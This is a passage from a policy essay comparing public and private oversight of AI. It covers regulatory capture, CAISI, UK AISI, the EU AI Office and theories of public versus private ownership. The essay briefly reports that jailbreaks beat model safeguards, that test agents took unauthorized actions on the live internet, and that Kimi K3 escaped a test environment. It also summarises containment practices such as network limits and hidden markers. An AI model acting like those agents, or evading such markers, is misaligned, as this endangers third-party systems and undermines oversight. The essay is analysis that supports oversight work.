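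Courts are less partisan but can usually enforce only legal duties. Under the American Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally has to publish a draft rule, invite comments and consider them before it decides. A judge can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important objection. But a unit that tests models under voluntary agreements makes no rules, so outsiders can't use this procedure to influence or challenge its work.

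### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the normal case. In his view, industries generally seek regulation and get it designed for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors.

Capture can happen even in a democracy because the benefits of a bad rule are concentrated and the costs are spread thinly. Suppose weakening a safety rule would save five AI companies $200 million each and cost 300 million people $10 each in expected harm. The companies would gain $1 billion and the public would lose $3 billion. But each company would have good reason to spend millions lobbying for the change, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $10.

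AI regulation seems particularly prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three features that increase the risk in any sector: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise ask experts for help, and those experts often work for the companies.

Wei and colleagues asked their experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models, how the industry influences American AI policy. These were the channels they mentioned most:

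| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer debate towards some problems and solutions and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately, at dinners and at briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies provide funding and computing power that researchers depend on |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models and publicise favourable ones |
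| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' technical or social standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies shape news coverage, which then influences officials |

Most of these channels involve no bribery, and an honest official could be influenced through any of them. A congressional aide who knows little about AI may sincerely adopt the views of the only experts who have time to explain it. Industry employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.

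Stigler expected large firms to favour strict rules that small rivals couldn't afford, and many critics of AI regulation fear the same. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the interviews. One expert thought that regulatory barriers would hardly matter when training a model already costs billions of dollars. Most of the experts were more worried about weak rules or none.

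Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), complained that people allege capture much more often than they prove it. An industry may like a rule because the rule is sensible. To prove capture, one should say what policy would have served the public, show that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's wishes, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about.

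Few claims about AI meet this standard. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think American AI policy was already captured. Birhane and colleagues later found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles and called for treating the problem as an emergency. But some of their instances concern companies breaking or stretching copyright, privacy and labour laws, which can be wrong without corrupting any overseer. They also say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs.

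Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on American AI policy to test whether companies might capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. Businesses cited less evidence than others in comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. Companies using this tactic should have cited more evidence than others, so the finding makes capture through comments alone less likely. It doesn't rule out capture by other means, such as lobbying in private meetings. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.

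The experts' 14 goals make capture hard to prove, because people who disagree about what serves the public can't agree on whether a policy has moved away from it. A captured AI agency could defend itself by claiming that its policies promote innovation, and a critic could call an honest agency captured because it gives innovation more weight than he would.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which makes a useful regulation less useful. Only strong capture is a good reason to do without a regulator. They looked for ways to prevent or limit weak capture, and Wei and colleagues propose several for AI, including more technical experts in government, independent funding for research and better access for civil society groups. These measures would change an agency's design but keep it in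 public hands.

### Whom people blame

Selfish officials may still be cautious because people blame them unevenly. A drug regulator is blamed more for approving a dangerous medicine, whose victims appear on television, than for delaying a good one, because the patients who die waiting seldom know that it could have saved them. *Wilson on Bureaucracy Belated Review* (2013) quotes Wilson making a similar point about police chiefs, who rarely lose their jobs because crime has risen but can easily lose them if someone persuades the public that officers beat a prisoner.

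Suppose an AI model has a probability p of causing harm H, and otherwise brings a benefit B. The public gains on average from its release when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H. If B and H are equal, this is true whenever p is below 50%. But an official who gets ten times as much blame for the harm as credit for the benefit will approve the model only when p is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Officials are biased toward caution because they take the blame for a disaster and enjoy little of the benefit of a release. A developer has the opposite bias, since it enjoys much of that benefit and can't pay for the damage a disaster would cause. For severe risks, a public overseer could therefore protect people better than a company even if both were equally selfish. But the official will also block some models that people would have been better off having.

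But the official fears blame more than harm. The official would have little reason for caution if nobody could trace the harm to the decision, or if the harm would appear only after the official retired. Wilson also thought that people judge agencies by their procedures when goals are unclear. An official who wants to avoid blame may then care more about completing every form than about finding an unfamiliar danger.

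Rivalry between states can reverse this bias. If a president will dismiss anyone who seems to be letting China win, officials have an obvious reason to avoid delay. An official who expects ten times as much blame for falling behind as for an accident would approve the model in the example at any risk below about 91%. Companies have a reason to encourage this thinking. According to Wei and colleagues, company representatives regularly tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. Asymmetric blame is therefore not a permanent safeguard, because politicians can change what they punish officials for.

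### The sceptics' case against state control

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, argued in 2024 that even people who greatly fear AI should not want governments to control it. He accepts that competition and externalities may push companies to develop AI too fast. But he thinks this justifies government involvement only if governments can reliably improve the companies' incentives, and he gives three reasons to doubt that they can.

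One problem is myopia. Most of the harm from a global disaster would fall outside any single country and after the next election, so politicians have little reason to consider it. Tabarrok compares this with climate change and public debt, where governments have willingly passed large burdens to future generations.

Another is military competition. Governments want AI for weapons and surveillance, and rules for private companies would not stop governments from racing one another. He points to nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian use but built enough weapons to threaten the whole world. If they treated AI the same way, progress might slow overall while the most dangerous uses advanced faster than the rest.

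His third reason is rent-seeking, the pursuit of special benefits through politics at other people's expense. He notes that at a 2023 Senate hearing on AI, senators asked about royalties for local news media and the country singer Garth Brooks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar worry about a central AI regulator, which could face pressure from AI companies and also from teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose incomes AI threatens.

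Tabarrok adds that successful campaigns can backfire. He argues that powerful laws environmentalists won in the 1970s now obstruct clean energy, because one of them exempts oil and gas projects but not solar or wind farms. A licensing law for AI might likewise serve purposes its supporters never intended.

These are serious objections to the assumption that public bodies serve the public, but they are a weaker case for leaving safety to companies, which also have little financial reason to consider harm abroad or in the distant future. One reader objected that regulating companies and building military AI are separate decisions, so a government might do either without the other. The reader also thought that slowing commercial research would slow military AI, since much of the basic science comes from companies. That is plausible while the armed forces depend on commercial models, but less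 so if they build their own.

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *A simple model of AI governance* (March 2026) that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government, whichever administration is in power. He gave no reasons. But he also predicted that a federal government without any say over AI would "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wanted lasting government interference that is somewhat useful for safety and gives officials some control, and a sense of control, but not too much.

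Cowen's statement is about who should hold powerful AI, not who should check it. Someone could agree that a government should not own frontier models and still want a public body to inspect them. His own proposal includes some public oversight, though partly to keep politicians satisfied. An overseer that exists to make officials feel in control could do that without being good at finding dangers, so his condition that the interference be useful matters a great deal.

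### Who can contest a bad decision

Someone who accepts most of what sceptics believe about officials can still prefer public overseers, because people who are neither customers nor owners can contest a public body's failings. A customer can leave an AI company, and a shareholder can sell its shares or, with a large enough stake, sue. Hospital managers who fear that someone will use the company's model to attack their hospital can do none of these things, but they can vote, lobby their representatives, comment on a draft rule, and perhaps challenge the final rule in court.

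The research on public comments is a small example. Most of the comments were already public, and Tran and colleagues used the Freedom of Information Act to request 146 that weren't from the agencies. They had no comparable right to ask an AI company for its internal papers. The non-profits worried about OpenAI's restructuring had no vote in the company, but they could petition California's attorney general.

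A right to object doesn't guarantee influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came without any change to the binding text. Individuals also tend to contribute less detail than organisations, and they sent most of the 10,452 comments that Tran and colleagues left out of their analysis as too short to contain much substance.

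Citizens also need information and time to contest a decision. They can't challenge a test whose results are secret, and a court ruling two years after a catastrophe would come too late for its victims. People in other countries might suffer as much from an American model as Americans would, but they can't vote in American elections, so this reply answers only part of Tabarrok's point about harm abroad.

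In a democracy, people usually have rights of this kind against public bodies but not against companies, which gives the ownership claim some support. But the law determines which bodies are subject to these rights. A legislature can exempt a security agency from disclosure, and it can require a private auditor to publish its findings, hear objections from outsiders and answer to a court.

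## How government AI safety institutions have acted

The US testing unit CAISI, its British counterpart UK AISI and the European Union's AI Office are all public bodies that examine advanced AI, but their governments have designed them very differently. This suggests that public ownership is not the main thing that determines how an overseer behaves.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
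| Legal basis | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with no law of its own | Part of the UK's science and technology department, with no law of its own | Part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act |
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Comes out of the Commission's budget |
| Who appoints and can remove the head | The Commerce Department, though the White House intervened in 2026 | The department | The Commission |
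| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal right to evaluate general-purpose models |
| Power to compel | None | None | Can demand information, order changes or withdrawal, and fine |
| Publications | Reports on named models until a halt in June 2026, with at least one exception; guidance since | Test results and research on frontier models | Guidelines and a code of practice |
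| Other goals | Innovation and American leadership over China | National security, crime prevention, economic growth | Uptake of AI, fundamental rights |

Estimates of the gap between the American and British budgets depend on what is included. The Associated Press puts the American unit's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer adds half of the loan, for a total of $15 million in 2026, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. Either way, the American unit is tiny compared with the companies it tests; in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $10 million of revenue roughly every 80 minutes.

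### CAISSI's names and directors

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

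Officials said CAISI's 2025 name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. But Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make the unit permanent, said it had kept many of the same functions under both presidents. It continued to test models, so the new name is weak evidence that its conduct changed.

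The turnover of directors is more worrying. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over CAISI in April 2026, and the White House forced him out four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials attributed the decision to the administration's feud with the company.

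A director who has just left a developer may well favour it, so the White House may have had a legitimate concern. But it could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic's models, and it could have reviewed his employment history before he started. He also served only four days, which was too short for anyone to judge his work.

His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The evidence for Fall's dismissal is thinner than for Burns's, however. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described the appointment as interim from the outset. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head as well.

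### The halt to public reports

Before Trump returned to office, the unit published unflattering results about American models. In November 2024, it and UK AISI reported on their joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that most of the publicly known "jailbreaks" they tried (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards) worked.

The unit's best-known later reports concern Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in spring 2026 the unit judged a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the leading American models.

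In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out Trump's new executive order on AI. The order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. According to the Hindustan Times, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

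The newspaper's account of the halt relied on unnamed sources. It quoted a White House reply that praised Cairncross and did not dispute the story. Republican Senator Ted Budd, who also relied on press reports, seems to have been the first member of Congress to object publicly. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces his letter of 30 June, in which he argued that open findings help other researchers and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He also pointed out that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

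The halt was only partial. On 23 July NIST posted on its website the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes reported the number of tasks, the margins of error and the main weaknesses of the exercise, such as that no one was defending the network. An outside expert could judge much of the work from these details.

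The institutes found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting attacks. But they tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most those models could do. The results therefore did not show how well the American models' safeguards would have worked in the same tests.

Reports like these warn the public about real dangers and also help American companies sell their models. Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 13 August that the unit had also stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study those models and publish as appropriate. If he is right, the government did not simply allow the reports that helped American companies and block the rest. He asked Lutnick to justify the blocked reports, the departures of both directors and the removal from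 public view of testing agreements with companies.

In October the unit, together with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break out of their limits. In November it asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means the help a model gives a user beyond what the user already knows. Such documents let outsiders criticise the government's methods, but nobody can learn from them which models are dangerous.

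Scale, a private company, published more about how models behave. Its DualChem benchmark has 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 models and reported that they mostly answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the test data must stay hidden because models learn from widely shared tests. That is a good reason for a public tester to keep its questions secret too, but it doesn't justify hiding the results.

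### Decisions that CAISI did not make

CAISI could not compel developers, but the Commerce Department, which oversees it, could. On 12 June the department used export law to require a licence for Anthropic's newest models, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to remove public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the administration's request. At the end of the month the department withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reconsider.

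Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, so the government had a safety reason to step in. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Yet Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the decision. The decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, a former AI adviser and several business leaders.

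The administration may have reached the right decision, but outsiders had no way to check. In August five Democratic senators complained of a "black-box" process that could drive customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked in their letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026) what public process and standards the administration had used. By then the White House had reportedly finished a voluntary framework for testing models without making its contents public.

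Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in November the administration declined to produce key documents about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. So far, the right to request a public body's documents has helped less in this case than supporters of public oversight might hope.

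### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a report by The Information relayed by CNA, a Singapore broadcaster. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the unit. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the unit's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

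Critics fear politicisation, with the White House altering or muting findings in deference to the technology industry. Their worry is more credible because Cairncross, who had helped to stop the unit's public reports, would now supervise some of its leaders. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumers, privacy and civil rights.

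Others expect the unit to gain prominence and perhaps money. The June decision on Anthropic's models gives them a reasonable argument, because good tests are of little use if decision-makers ignore them. Britain also shows that a testing institute can be close to the head of government and still publish. Jade Leung, who argued in 2018 that companies should lead AI governance, is now both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

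Both readings could be correct, since staff may gain influence over a decision while losing the freedom to contradict it in public. Suppose they warn the president that a model is dangerous and he lets the company release it anyway. If they can publish their warning, voters and legislators will know that he overruled them. Otherwise, their greater influence benefits the public only to the extent that the president uses their advice well.

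### The bill to put the unit into law

The unit has no statute of its own, so an administration can rename, move or shrink it fairly easily. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June for a bill that would establish the unit in law. The bill, Obernolte's H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the unit again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million but withdrew it. House rules had capped the authorisation at $20 million, according to Transformer.

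Funding affects whether CAISI can do its job. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI could use more resources because the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Even so, Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

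The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the unit out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, State or War, because Commerce's main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. Moving it to the Department of War would create a different conflict, because the armed forces buy the models.

A statute would make the unit harder to abolish, but it would not by itself stop a president from replacing the head or keeping results secret. To prevent that, Congress would need to add terms such as a duty to publish. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner on a wider AI bill, may press ahead with the wider bill without him.

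### UK AISI and voluntary access

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023, around the time of its international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Like the American unit, the institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A developer that agrees may give the institute much more access than an ordinary customer gets, including versions of the model with safeguards switched off. But the developer can decide how long the testers have and what they see, and it can release the model whatever they find.

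Developers seem to take UK AISI's work seriously. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI has been more useful, but the companies choose what to include, and CAISI may have reported its findings only inside government.

UK AISI also publishes in its own name. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it said it had found jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests in every system it had tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get around one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. From results like these, the public can learn both that safeguards can fail and that developers can improve them.

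In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This could be called a retreat, since biased systems can do real harm, or defended as a sensible division of labour for a small team. The change affected what the institute looked for but, unlike the halt in the United States, did not end its public reports.

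On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It made agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind later that year. They cover security research with the institute, but the government also hopes they will bring economic growth and, in OpenAI's case, investment in data centres. A minister seeking investment from a company has a reason to dislike a damaging report about its models. The institute's published findings show little sign of such pressure, though outsiders wouldn't see a report that a minister had stopped.

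### The UK AISI test incident

In July 2026, agents that UK AISI was running in a test took unauthorized actions on the live internet. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures in their own tests that year, so public ownership did not protect the institute from a mistake that private developers also made. According to Khanna, the Chinese model Kimi K3 also escaped a third party's test environment in August and reached the open internet.

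The incident is stronger evidence about UK AISI's competence than about its motives. It had no product to rush to market and no shareholders to please, but an overseer with good intentions can still fail to keep an agent inside its test environment. An overseer that tests dangerous abilities can itself create an externality, because the owners of unrelated computer systems bear part of the risk and have no say in the test.

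The practices that CAISSI and the two American security agencies issued in October address this problem and cover organisations that evaluate agents as well as those that train them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that testers limit an agent to approved parts of the network and plant hidden markers that reveal when it has gone further. They also recommend using outside auditors and telling the public about incidents as early as feasible, where appropriate.

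These standards make sense for a public institute too. If a government tester asks companies to disclose their accidents but is vague about its own, companies will have an excuse to be vague as well. The institute also needs someone other than the developers to check its controls, because it depends on the developers for access, and they depend on it for favourable findings.

### The EU AI Office and its powers

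The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 and gave it the job of supervising general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Act's duties for the makers of these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which gives it a reason to cooperate even when a test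 may go badly. The developer has a right to respond before it is fined and can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

Before August the Office mainly prepared the rules. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter requires makers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks and report to the Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act is still legally binding on Meta, whereas the commitments that companies made to the Biden administration were voluntary.

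After a few months of enforcement, it is too early to tell how the Office will use its powers. Investigations take time, and a severe order against an American company would have political consequences, since Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American firms. A Commission worried about European exports might accept a private promise from a developer when it should have restricted a model.

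The Office also has a duty to promote AI in Europe. Separate teams within it handle safety, compliance and support for innovation, so it employs both officials who want more European companies to adopt AI and officials who may have to withdraw a popular model. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market. The American breaches of 2026 happened during training and testing, when the Office has less power to act before harm occurs.

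The EU's design fixes a weakness that the British and American institutes share. If a developer stopped cooperating with UK AISI, the institute could do little except tell the public, whereas the AI Office could fine the developer. However, the AI Office's legal powers don't guarantee that it has enough skilled staff to know when a fine is justified.

### Political control in China

Chinese regulators have strong powers over AI companies, but protecting the public is only one of their aims. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion. Its 2023 rules require such services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. The same system also covers dangers that worry Western experts, such as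 people losing control of AI, which an official 2025 safety framework discusses. An official may therefore block a model as a "security" failure because it would help someone make a weapon, or because it answers honestly about the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square. A regulator can be publicly owned, legally powerful and capably staffed and still protect the government from its citizens, which refutes the strong public-good assumption.

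### The state as a customer

Democratic governments, too, want things from AI other than safety. The US defence department buys AI models for its own use, and in 2026 it came into conflict with Anthropic over who should limit that use. It had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and later demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and it argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement.

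The department replied that a company should not decide how an elected government defends the country. Friedman's argument supports this position, since he denied that executives have any right to make public policy. But the principle works only if somebody in government sets adequate limits, and much military use of AI is lawful mostly because Congress has not yet thought about it, rather than because Congress has considered and approved it.

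In late February, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a hostile country might use for sabotage. The government could have bought from someone else, and OpenAI agreed to supply the department within hours. The designation also discouraged defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

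Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but able to work with other agencies while the courts considered whether the government had acted lawfully.

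The dispute matters for oversight because the same administration checks Anthropic's models. The White House removed Burns from CAISI in April, during the dispute, and the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Mythos and Fable in June. Officials may have had good security reasons for the controls, which they withdrew within weeks. But a company that has just fought the government over a contract can't easily tell a safety decision from a punishment, and neither can the public when the tests behind the decision stay secret.

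The defence department, a customer of AI companies, has since gained more say in federal AI policy. Also in June, Trump signed a memorandum that directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and replaces a Biden-era directive centred on civil rights and privacy, according to Lau and colleagues. The memorandum gave the defence department 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. Later in the year, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, joined the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, the Associated Press reported. Michael had led the department's side of the argument with Anthropic.

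## Public and private safety records in other industries

The public bodies that test AI are too few, too new and too different from one another for their record to show how public bodies compare with private ones in general. Older industries allow a fairer comparison, because thousands of public and private operators do the same work under the same safety rules. Two theories make opposite predictions about whether public or private operators should do better.

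### Why private owners might cut too much

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. The choice matters because no contract for running a prison, for example, can foresee every situation, and in their theory the prison's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. If a contract could specify everything that matters, the choice would make no difference, because the government could demand the same from a public or a private operator.

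Suppose a prison's manager can save money by hiring cheaper guards, but this would make the prison less safe. A private owner can do this without asking anyone and keep the saving, while a public manager needs the government's permission. Because the government cares about safety, it and the manager bargain over the saving minus the harm.

Let e be the cost of the manager's effort, c(e) the money that effort saves and b(e) the value of the quality lost. The best outcome for society maximises c(e) − b(e) − e. The private owner instead maximises c(e) − e, because he does not bear the loss of quality. The public manager gets at most half of the net gain, so at best he maximises ½[c(e) − b(e)] − e. The private owner therefore cuts costs more than is best for society, and the public manager cuts them less.

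Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm the cuts do. In this invented example, c(e) is 4√e and all amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Quality lost per dollar saved | Owner | Money saved | Quality lost | Effort | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 cents | Private | 8.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | −2.00 |
| 75 cents | Public | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 25 cents | Private | 8.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
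| 25 cents | Public | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.69 |

Managers can also look for ways to improve the service. A private owner must persuade the government to pay for an improvement, and in the model he gets half of its value. A public manager gets half at most, and less if the government can replace him and still carry out his idea. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* offers a different reason for public managers' weak incentives, which is that governments are more willing to cover their losses.

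The theory therefore predicts that private owners will always have lower costs, but the quality they provide may be higher or lower. Public ownership is clearly better only if cost cuts destroy nearly as much value as they save, and if either improvements matter little or public employees have about as much reason to make them as private owners do.

Hart and colleagues thought that prisons came close to meeting these conditions, especially maximum-security prisons, where contracts can't specify when guards may use force, but they had little evidence. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two public prisons reported 21 and 51. But the state's evaluators rated all three prisons highly and warned that the prisons might have counted injuries differently.

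Another of their examples is a private detention centre in New Jersey, where the contractor, ESMOR, won the work with a low bid that assumed low wages. Its contract specified the types of workers it should hire, but still allowed it to employ former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken its contract by giving guards too little training. The government agency that hired ESMOR was partly responsible for the failure, because it had not done all it could to enforce the contract.

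In the basic model, politicians care only about society. When Hart and colleagues dropped that assumption, the results depended on how politicians misbehaved. Politicians who take bribes privatise too much, because a secure private contract is worth a larger bribe than a public job, while those who use public jobs to reward supporters privatise too little. In this theory, ownership affects safety, but whether a public or private owner is better depends on the service and the government.

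### Why public bodies might comply less

Most theories of regulation assume that the regulated body is a firm. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro ask what changes when that body is another part of government, such as a city's water department. They assume that any operator will obey a rule if it expects to lose less by obeying it than by breaking it.

New equipment costs public and private operators the same, but public operators have more trouble paying for it. A private firm can often pass the expense on to its customers or ask a price regulator to approve it. The head of a public utility has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes, and voters may object.

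A private firm that breaks a rule is more likely than a public body to be punished, and it may also lose customers and investors. A public body has few competitors and seldom closes, and its political allies may get it an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of legal and administrative fights over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption through legislation.

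Konisky and Teodoro apply similar reasoning to regulators, who punish a violation when tolerating it would be worse for them than punishing it. Punishing a public body is harder for them than punishing a firm, because a public body is more likely to win an appeal and may provide a service the regulator relies on. Officials may also sympathise with fellow public servants. A fine on a city's water department takes money from the public the regulator is supposed to protect, and a threat to close the department is hardly credible. They point out that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not put the US Navy out of business.

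Suppose a water filter costs $2 million and the fine for not having one is $10 million. A firm with a 25% chance of being fined expects to lose $2.5 million without the filter, so it buys one. A city utility with a 15% chance expects to lose $1.5 million, and its director would also have to fight for higher water bills to pay for it, so the utility doesn't buy one.

The two theories can both be true because they cover different parts of safety. Hart and colleagues expect private owners to neglect what the rules leave out, while Konisky and Teodoro expect public bodies to break the rules. Official records of violations can therefore test the second theory but provide little evidence about the first, since a private plant might stay within every legal limit and still skimp on everything the limits don't cover.

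### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro tested their theory on two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. They controlled for size, local poverty and unemployment, the state, the year and the operator's previous violations.

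| Operators | Type of violation | Public compared with private | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals | Any failure to comply during the year | 9% more likely | About 1 percentage point |
| Power plants and hospitals | High-priority violation | 20% more likely | About 1 percentage point |
| Water utilities | Health violations | 14% more | 0.02 a year |
| Water utilities | Monitoring violations | 29% more | 0.18 a year |

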